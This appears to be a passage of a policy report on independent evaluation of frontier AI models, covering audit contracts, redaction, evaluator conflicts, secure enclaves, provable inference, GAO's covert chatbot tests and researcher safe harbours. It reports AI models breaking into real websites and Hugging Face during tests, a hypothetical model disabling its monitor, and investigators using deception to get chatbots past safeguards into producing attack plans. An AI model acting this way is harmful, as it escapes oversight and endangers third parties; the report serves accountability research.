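A developer's comments can also soften a report without changing any fact in it. After OpenAI commented on the August report about the Hugging Face break-in, the researchers from METR and Redwood Research changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). The researchers said that, apart from exclusions they had marked, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. The changes may have improved the report, but journalists tend to repeat what a report emphasises, and readers can't compare the published version with the draft.

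METR reviewed OpenAI's testing of its open models and recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for its risk thresholds. To show how OpenAI followed up, METR's review compared a draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR (2025) did so and explained the edit in a footnote, adding that its conclusions had not changed. The footnote matters because comparing drafts is one of the few ways to show whether a company acted on advice.

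An evaluator can limit pressure from the developer by asking for comments in writing and setting a deadline, such as ten working days, after which it may publish. Repairs need a deadline too. Delaying publication protects users if the report describes a new way around a safeguard, but a company that takes six months to fix the problem can dismiss the finding as out of date. The report should give the dates when the evaluator found the problem, told the company and confirmed the repair.

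### Redaction

Redaction protects trade secrets, customers and security. Its effect on a finding depends on how much the developer may remove. Under the agreement it described in October, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Sizov's examples are customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified.

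The terms of the November assessment allowed much broader redactions. METR reports that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator goes inside a company to see. The work had begun in August, so the two sides may have kept to older terms. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is legitimate, but pursuing it was bound to remove a lot of evidence from an assessment of how fast Anthropic was accelerating, because the best proof that a research method saves time may be a description of the method.

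An evaluator who has seen the removed passages can at least tell readers whether the cuts were reasonable. When Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks in 2025, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. In an online comment on the GPT-5 evaluation, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had left out: details of OpenAI's answers to its checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of it had affected the conclusions. A short list like this rules out many of the worse omissions a reader might imagine, though readers still have to trust METR.

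A contract could also give redactions an expiry date. A training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in two years, and the evaluator could then publish the full text.

### Results about internal models

OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts include a rule that evaluators must keep unreleased models' outputs confidential. Such a rule protects product plans and stops rivals from learning what a company's next model can do. But if the company never releases the model, findings about it may never be published, even if it behaved very badly. The rule matters for OpenAI's November pilots because Transluce is due to examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use.

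The two sides could agree on different publication rules for findings about behaviour and findings about capability. A finding such as "An unreleased model tried to disable its monitor in 4 of 200 runs" reveals almost nothing about how the company built the model or how well it writes code. If the company objects even to publishing that, the contract can set a publication date, such as six months after the test, that applies whether or not the model is public by then.

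### What employees say

Evaluators inside a company learn a lot from conversation, but what an engineer says in an interview may be mistaken, out of date or easy to trace back to the speaker. One solution is to let the evaluator cite such remarks only when the company confirms them in an attestation. This prevents some errors and gives readers a statement that the company can't easily disown.

Requiring the company to confirm employees' remarks before publication lets it choose which remarks readers hear about. If an engineer says that nobody reads half of the monitoring alerts, the company can keep that out of the report by declining to confirm it. A fairer term would let the evaluator report the remark without identifying the speaker and add that the company did not confirm it. If the company gives a different account, the evaluator should publish both. The company should also attest that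 it won't punish employees for answering questions within the agreed scope, since employees who fear punishment will say little of use.

### Escalation and the board

In its pilot, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee when it disagrees with the company's staff over a redaction. This keeps the manager whose work looks bad from making the final decision. But OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it still decides, and a slow appeal can delay a report until after the model is released. A contract should set a time limit for each stage of an appeal and specify what the evaluator can publish in the meantime.

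The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter calls for evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with company boards. One way to provide this is to deliver the unredacted report to a board committee. Evidence too sensitive to publish then reaches people who can delay a release. But the company can also answer critics by saying its board has seen everything, even if the board ignored the report. The public version should therefore state when the committee received the full report and whether it responded.

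### Disclosing refusals and their effects

An evaluator can secure the right to tell readers when it has lost a dispute over access or redaction. Transluce has this right in its pilot. METR had a similar right at Anthropic and used it to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The right has limits, because some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

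OpenAI's assurance that evaluators can mention large cuts is weaker, because a cut's length is a poor guide to its importance. Removing one number could ruin a finding, while removing ten pages of code might not matter. Evaluators should be free to say whether the published evidence is enough to support each conclusion.

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report shows why this freedom is valuable. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

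METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic was less certain in private than in public, and nobody with access only to the public report could have learned this.

### The Forum's checklist and letter

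Evaluators are in a weak position when they negotiate these terms one contract at a time, so the AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set common ones. Its AEF-1 checklist covers access, time, control of the work and independence. To show independence, the evaluator confirms that the developer had no organisational or financial control over it, discloses conflicts of interest such as shareholdings, and states whether anyone on the evaluation was also working for the developer or a direct competitor. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

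The letter of September 2026 has five conditions for embedded evaluation:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Leading AI companies do not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. Each company takes in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
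3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies limit non-disclosure agreements, and may redact only within a limited time and to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them, and funding continues after such findings.
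5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

The third condition would deny Anthropic the right to redact information simply because it is non-public. It might not have restored much of the evidence missing from METR's assessment, though, because Anthropic could argue that most of its cuts protected critical intellectual property. The second condition may help more with disputes over hidden evidence. A company can dismiss one evaluator's conclusion as a misreading of evidence that nobody else can see, but it would have a much harder time dismissing three evaluators who have seen the same material and agree.

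### Conflicts of interest

A company can also dismiss a finding by questioning the evaluator's motives, and the public can distrust a favourable finding for the same reason. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's safeguards against this have many gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund many of the Forum's members, and that staff move between the companies, the charities and the members. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and wrote a second critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

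Bak-Coleman's point about recent employment is the easiest to accept. The AEF-1 question covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, whereas the journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. He found that someone credited in METR's review of four AI companies had recently left OpenAI, one of the four, and that the report's checklist did not mention this. Former employees can be very good evaluators because they know where to look, but readers should know who they are.

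The question about simultaneous employment also misses job offers. METR could correctly answer "No" to it even though one member of the team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR did not hide them. Disclosure may not be enough here, because the team was small and the evidence mostly redacted, so readers had to rely heavily on the team's judgment. METR's own policy suggests asking whether full details of the conflict would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment", and for many readers they probably would. METR could have avoided the problem by taking that person off the work when the talks began.

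Another gap concerns competitors' investments in assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the arrangement. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but OpenAI could respond to criticism from Goodfire by citing a rival's investment, and readers could question Goodfire's praise because OpenAI is its client. The Forum's letter is stricter than its checklist because it rules out evaluators that any leading AI company owns or governs, though a minority investment might not count as either.

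Donors' influence is harder to assess. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies, and asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the groups that check oil companies. The comparison shows why the public might be suspicious, but not that any donor has changed a result. Donors could also bias evaluators toward alarming findings, because much of this money comes from people who worry about AI causing a catastrophe, and a developer could use that to dismiss such a finding. Listing the main donors and their known AI investments would let readers consider both possibilities.

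A checklist cannot remove evaluators' hope of being invited back, or the need for good relationships that METR admitted had influenced its four-company review. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot be a real check because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. He says an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

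METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it goes easy on Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about overall risk. A few months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This shows that one company tolerated one harsh review, although METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning, not accused it of dangerous conduct. We still don't know what METR might have written if its access had not been at stake.

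METR (2025) reported that its staff contributed to AEF-1, so METR is well placed to help fix the gaps in it. The Forum could add questions about work for the developer or its rivals in the past four years, job discussions during the evaluation, close relatives and friends at the company, and donors' investments. Until then, an evaluator can disclose this information voluntarily, before the developer or a critic finds it.

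### Who pays and who chooses

Unlike METR, Accenture is evaluating Anthropic for a fee. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should not be financially dependent, and it acknowledged when it hired Accenture that pooled or government funding would be better.

Pooled funding, in which several companies pay into a common fund, prevents any single company from punishing an evaluator by ending its contract. But if each company still chooses its own evaluator from those the fund supports, it can choose a lenient one.

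The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. In an invented example, four evaluators have 80%, 70%, 60% and 30% chances of finding the same kind of flaw, and the company, knowing this, prefers the one least likely to find anything. Requiring a detection rate of at least 50% for accreditation would exclude the 30% evaluator, but the company could still choose the 60% one unless the clearinghouse made the assignment.

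| Arrangement | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| Company chooses from all four | 30% |
| Company chooses from accredited evaluators | 60% |
| Clearinghouse assigns one of the four at random | 60% on average |
| Clearinghouse assigns an accredited evaluator at random | 70% on average |

Accreditation removes the worst evaluator, and random assignment stops the company from picking the most lenient of the rest. In practice nobody knows evaluators' detection rates this precisely, so an accrediting body would have to test evaluators on models with planted flaws. It would also need to avoid requirements so expensive that only large consulting firms could meet them.

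The clearinghouse has two weaknesses. Congress would have to create it, and because joining is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can stay out. The federation also warns that American agencies are becoming more exposed to partisan influence, which could affect the clearinghouse's choice of auditors.

AI companies could adopt part of the plan without waiting for Congress. They could pay into a fund run by people who don't work for them, and let those people choose the evaluators. The fund could
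 refuse to pay for any evaluation unless the company agreed to limits on redaction and gave the evaluators a right to disclose refusals. A small non-profit would then no longer have to negotiate those terms alone with the company it hopes to examine.

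## Meeting developers' reasons for secrecy

Developers would have less reason to redact reports or refuse access if they could protect their secrets in other ways, and some of those secrets deserve protection. The most serious risk is theft of a model's weights. Anyone with a copy could run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals, and the developer could never get the copy back. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists other things a developer may want to hide, including a model's architecture, training methods and data. A visitor who learns a training method can describe it to a rival without copying a file. Developers also have to protect the details of their safety filters and any personal information in usage logs or training data, which privacy law may stop them from sharing.

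These reasons don't justify every refusal. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary ID, so that evaluators can tell whether they tested the released version without learning how it works. They also mention worse motives for secrecy, since a developer might hide its training data to avoid copyright claims, or keep version names vague so that it can have one model tested and sell another. A developer that cites security should be able to say what a thief or rival would gain from the particular thing it is withholding.

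### When outside tests cause harm

In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) described two sets of outside cybersecurity tests in which its models had acted on real systems. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one of them. To measure the models' full ability, it had given them internet access and turned off the filters that detect hacking. The models were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but the institute had not told them explicitly how they could use the internet. The institute identified 19 incidents, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. The test began on 25 July. The institute noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

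Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, told the models in its test that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into that site. Irregular paused its tests and, at the time of OpenAI's account, had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

Both cases are good evidence that evaluators need strict isolation, live monitoring and clear rules for stopping a test. They are weaker evidence for keeping outsiders away, since OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face from an environment that OpenAI ran. OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. If it starts refusing these requests, evaluators will be unable to run tests with safeguards off, which many of them need. An evaluator can make refusal harder to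 justify by sending a containment plan with the request. The plan could include, for example, blocking all outgoing connections by default and giving fictional targets addresses ending in ".test", which nobody can register as a real site.

### What evaluators keep secret

Developers can also complain about evaluators' secrecy. In 2024 Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how well ChatGPT's search tool credits news articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) reports that researchers asked ChatGPT for the sources of 200 quotations, ten from each of 20 publishers. They chose quotations whose sources appeared in the top three results on Google or Bing. ChatGPT's answers were partly or entirely wrong for 153 quotations, and it acknowledged only seven times that it couldn't answer accurately. Forty of the quotations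 came from publishers that had blocked ChatGPT's search crawler. Even if its answers for all 40 were at least partly wrong, so were 113 of its other 160 answers.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that misattribution was "hard to address without the data and methodology that the Tow Center withheld", and called the test atypical. The Tow Center says it had described its method to OpenAI but had kept the data back until publication, when it posted them online. By that account, OpenAI's complaint was justified only about the data, and it mattered much less once anyone could download them. The test probably was atypical, because few people use a chatbot to trace quotations. The researchers also said that measuring the true error rate would take more rigorous work.

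If the Tow Center had sent OpenAI the quotations in advance, OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT on those 200 answers without otherwise improving the search tool. But if it had never released them, nobody could have checked whether some were too short to identify or had appeared in several newspapers. Releasing the data with the article was a sensible compromise for a test the researchers did not need to reuse, but it doesn't suit an evaluator who wants to run the same questions on every new model.

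Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem because each side needs something the other wants to keep private. Evaluators usually give up more privacy, because a developer that runs the API can see every question they send. Some developers offer not to store the questions, but evaluators can't verify that. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore test commercial models on a "semi-private" set and keep another set fully private.

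Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests from clues such as speed and steering wheel position, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the company could not have done this so precisely had it known less about the procedure. But Anthropic once said it could have helped METR's predecessor find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the planned tests. Sharing a few practice questions would let a developer give this help without seeing the real test.

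### Secure rooms and remote queries

The simplest protection for a developer is a secure room. The evaluator works in the developer's offices on company computers, copies nothing, and leaves with notes that the company has checked. The evaluator can examine even the weights this way, but readers have to rely on the evaluator's account of what was there. The main expenses are travel and staff time, which can keep visits short, as with the investigators who had six days at OpenAI. A secure room doesn't prove that the model being tested is the one customers use. It also does little to protect the evaluator's secrets, because the tests run on the developer's machines.

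With remote queries, the evaluator writes a program, the company runs it on private data, and only an approved output comes back. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 pilot in which OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, worked with the video platform Dailymotion. Outside researchers could study which videos the platform had shown without seeing the underlying data. There were similar pilots with Twitter and LinkedIn.

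Someone has to review the outputs together, because individually harmless totals can reveal a secret when combined. If one query counts the conversations about suicide among 1,000 users, and another counts them among the same users minus one, the difference reveals whether that person had any. Running the queries usually takes little computing, so this review is likely to be most of the work. The evaluator learns what the program returned, but not whether the company ran it on complete records. Such a system would not have detected that Facebook's dataset was missing half the users. The company also normally reads the evaluator's program, so remote queries suit usage logs better than tests the evaluator needs to keep secret.

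### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. This allows private tests of private models. The method relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a standard formula computes from files. Changing one letter of a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

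Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works roughly as follows:

1. The enclave starts an agreed program. The processor signs a statement saying which program is running, using a secret key that its manufacturer controls.
2. The developer and the evaluator check the signature. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test.
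3. The program runs the test and releases only the overall result.
4. The enclave signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public log.

Anyone can then confirm a specific model's result on a specific test without seeing either. If the developer also serves the model from an enclave, users can check that they are using the version that was tested.

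The prototype was slow and expensive because its enclave had no graphics chip. Running Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed version scored 59% on the graphics chip. A developer could fairly object that testing a compressed model means testing the wrong system.

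Newer graphics chips have largely removed both problems. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that protected mode slowed Nvidia's H100 chips by 4–8%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of 1–3% on the later B200 with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard settings. Even the higher loss is acceptable for a test that lasts a few days.

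Developers have begun to try this on real evaluations. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute that used an openly published model in place of Anthropic's own. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported a "double-blind" test of its commercial model Gemini, in which Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the weights. The unpublished questions came from Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. A developer of comparable size would now find it hard to argue that it must refuse tests with secret questions to protect its weights.

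Enclaves still require trust in the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack some of them. Google also supplied both the model and the cloud service, so a sceptic might prefer to repeat the test on another company's machines. Schnabl and colleagues point out that using several kinds of hardware makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because an attacker needs to break only one kind to steal the secrets.

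If the enclave releases only a score, the evaluator can't read the answers to look for false alarms, and the developer can't check for grading mistakes. The two sides could agree in advance that the enclave will also release a small random sample of the questions and answers. The evaluator would then retire those questions from future tests.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, and it doesn't require trust in a hardware manufacturer. The developer publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which ties it to those weights much as a hash would. It then supplies a proof with each answer that those weights produced it. Anyone who has the proofs, the questions and the grading rules can calculate the model's score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) demonstrated proofs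 of small models' test results.

Provable inference was long impractical for large models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The only earlier proof for that model had taken 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a rival system that proves more about each answer but does not hide the weights. The table combines Solberg's figures with those for FlashProve from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

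| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (about 17 billion active per token) | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one graphics chip | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Computing needed, compared with running the model normally | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
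| Time to check on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No, about 20,000 proofs would reveal them |
| What a proof covers by default | One token, the model's top choice after a given text | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |

Proving the answer to every customer's question would take too much computing time, but proving the answers in a test is manageable. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could prove the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each in about two and a half hours. An evaluator could reduce the work further by collecting all the answers and then demanding proofs for a random few. If the developer had used a different model for 10% of the answers, checking 30 at random would expose the substitution about 96% of the time.

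*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that checks only part of the computation behind each answer. Recording the computation took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, an older system, needed 388 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 7 billion parameters. But each check reveals some of the model's weights, which the developer of a closed model might not accept.

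A proof identifies the model directly, so evaluators don't need a reference copy or the statistical comparison of answers described earlier. If ordinary users received proofs too, they could confirm that they were getting the model the evaluators had tested. But the proof covers only the model, so a separate safety filter could still differ between the test and the product.

The proof also may not cover the exact model that customers use. Both systems replace the model's normal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding varies between machines. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86% of positions. A developer would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers or admit that the proof concerns a slightly different model. Bucknall and colleagues add that proposals for auditing with zero-knowledge proofs have assumed that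 the developer can see the whole test, so an enclave is better for evaluators who need to keep their questions secret.

### Committing to hashes before a test

Hashes are useful even without special hardware or proofs. If an evaluator publishes the hash of a test today and the test itself next year, anyone can confirm that the file hasn't changed. This takes almost no effort. The evaluator should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess the contents and confirm the guess by computing the hash.

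In an invented example, an evaluator randomly divides 400 questions about mixing medicines into sets A and B. Before the test, the evaluator and the developer publish hashes, shortened here to four characters.

| Date | Evaluator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Publishes hashes of set A (41c9) and set B (b7e0), including the grading rules | Publishes the hash of the model and its settings (9f2a) |
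| 8 June | Runs set A and finds 30 dangerous answers out of 200 | |
| 15 June | | Says the evaluator picked the questions after seeing the answers, and that the released model is different |
| 16 June | Shows set A to an agreed referee, who computes 41c9 | Shows the released model and its settings to the referee, who computes d305 |
| 22 June | Runs set B on the released model and finds 9 dangerous answers out of 200 | |

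The referee's check of set A disproves the complaint about the questions. The developer was right that it had released a different version, but the finding about the June model still stands. The retest supports a claim that the new version is safer, since a drop from 30 to 9 would rarely happen by chance. The developer could not have trained on set B, because it had seen only the hash.

The hashes don't prove that the model answering on 8 June was 9f2a. A dishonest developer could have published one model's hash and connected the evaluator to another. To rule that out, the two sides would have to run the test in an enclave or use zero-knowledge proofs. A dishonest evaluator could also publish hashes of 50 question sets and later reveal only the one that made the model look worst. The two sides should therefore agree on the number of sets beforehand, and the evaluator should report the result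 for every set it runs.

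## Access that does not depend on the developer's consent

Enclaves, proofs and agreed referees only work if the developer takes part. Without that cooperation, an evaluator can still test the public product as a customer, though the company may ban or sue them. Regulators, and in Europe some academics, have the legal power to demand evidence.

### The GAO's covert tests

In April 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, secretly tested four chatbots. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to find out how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each took less than 12 hours to produce information that could help someone plan an attack.

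According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and tested it once. Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that they opened individual accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. Their first prompts, based on academic studies and material from two research bodies, failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, using common ways around safeguards. They had decided to stop once a chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

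A developer can often answer such a test by saying that the dangerous-looking advice would not have worked, so GAO checked it. It consulted a bomb squad commander and an expert from an association of electric companies, and its investigators visited some of the suggested places. They built nothing and could not verify every step. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that they also found mistakes, including misplaced roads. GAO called a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out, a weaker claim than that the attack would succeed.

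The tests are strong evidence that these failures can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often they do. If GAO's method worked half the time, it would still succeed in all four tests about 6% of the time, and if it worked 20% of the time, it would do so in only about one in 600 sets of four tests. The results therefore make a low success rate unlikely, but they don't show that the method nearly always works. Readers also can't use them to rank the companies, because GAO did not reveal which chatbot gave which answers.

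GAO also says the chatbots took hours to assemble plans that would otherwise take weeks or months, although the information was not new. GAO would have needed a comparison group working with only a search engine to measure the time saved.

### What the companies replied

Google said that GAO had tested earlier models. That was true, since seven months passed between the tests and the report's release, but the reply Mascaro quotes gives no results for the newer models. GAO could have weakened this objection by rerunning its successful prompts on the current versions shortly before publication.

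Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. GAO had removed specific results and model details from the public report to prevent misuse. ABC News says it shared its findings with the companies on request. Anthropic's complaint is fair if GAO shared only a summary, but much weaker if GAO offered the transcripts.

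OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. That is less than 1%, but an attacker can get a useful plan without a high proportion of bad answers. If each response independently had the same chance of falling short, a conversation with 100 responses would contain at least one failure about 60% of the time. Several acceptable answers might also add up to a dangerous plan. OpenAI graded individual responses, so its count does not contradict GAO's finding about what the whole conversation produced.

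SpaceXAI, which makes Grok and was formerly called xAI, said that GAO's results came from paid American accounts, for which it has separate moderation policies. That is a good reason not to apply the results to free accounts, but it does little to reduce the safety concern, because an attacker can buy a subscription.

GAO's method would work for many other evaluators, but they should save every answer immediately. Two companies deleted parts of GAO's chat history the day after testing, and GAO could not tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or an error.

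### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbours

A third company suspended GAO's covert account after the tests. By then GAO had its evidence, but a university researcher who lost an account in the first week might have to abandon the study.

Companies can justify such bans by citing their terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) notes that these terms do not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to study threats to national security. Its review of seven leading developers' policies found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Many prominent AI companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who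 demonstrate flaws.

A company can also sue a researcher for breaking its terms, as X did after the Center for Countering Digital Hate scraped its posts. In the United States, it might add a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that covers access to a computer without authorisation. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring criminal charges under that law for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy also may not cover all AI research, according to Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne, quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, a researcher who tests whether a chatbot encourages eating disorders is not looking for a security flaw in the usual sense.

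A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from these consequences. In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt voluntarily. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over work the company authorised. HackerOne says a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that the company cannot withdraw the protection retroactively.

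Adopting the safe harbour does not change which products a company opens to testing, so researchers should check that the product they want to test is included. They should also get a separate promise about account bans, because a company that has agreed not to sue them can still stop their testing by banning their accounts. A company could let researchers register an account in advance, or give them a quick appeal to someone outside the team that suspended them.

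Companies that adopt HackerOne's terms can display a banner on their HackerOne page. CyberScoop's report on the launch named no AI developer that had done so, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and commissions their work, though researchers can also apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic protects people who look for reportable vulnerabilities, but expects them to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that one exists. That is enough for a researcher who needs one reproducible failure, but could be a problem for someone who needs 500 attempts to measure how often the failure occurs.

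A safe harbour does not protect criminals who claim to be researchers, because it covers only people who act in good faith. The company can still block dangerous requests or suspend an account while it investigates. It gives up only the option of punishing someone who turns out to have been doing honest research.

### The right to platform data in Europe

A safe harbour protects researchers while they use the access they already have. The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to more access. This right applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

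Under Article 40 of the Act, researchers can request a platform's internal data to study serious risks to the public or the platform's efforts to reduce them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge. This route opened in October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect.

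The regulator in the EU country where the platform is based, not the platform itself, vets the researchers and sends the platform a formal request. For Meta, TikTok and X, that country is Ireland. Researchers elsewhere can apply through their own national regulator, which makes an initial assessment before the Irish regulator decides.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it does not have the data or if providing access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. Suppose researchers ask how often teenagers see posts about self-harm, and the platform replies that it doesn't know its users' real ages. It would have to propose something else, such as figures based on the ages it estimates for advertising, whereas a company negotiating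 privately with an AI evaluator can refuse outright.

Article 40 also gives researchers a right to data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Researchers at non-profit groups can use this right without a regulator vetting them first. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. It found that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting this data independently, including by scraping, and that X's application process created unnecessary barriers. In the Commission's view, a platform's terms of service cannot override researchers' legal right to the data. Companies can challenge such decisions in the EU's courts.

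The Commission had preliminarily found that October that Meta's and TikTok's procedures were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. TikTok answered that loosening its safeguards could conflict with European privacy law. A company can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission decides, so they establish less than the decision against X. All three cases concern public data, and they leave open how regulators will treat a platform that calls its internal data a trade secret.

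The Act's main limit for AI is that it covers designated services rather than models. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well over the threshold. Designating that feature would let researchers study its risks to the public but would not give them a right to run new tests on an unreleased model.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

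The AI Act gives the Commission, but not independent researchers, stronger powers over models. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, which are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

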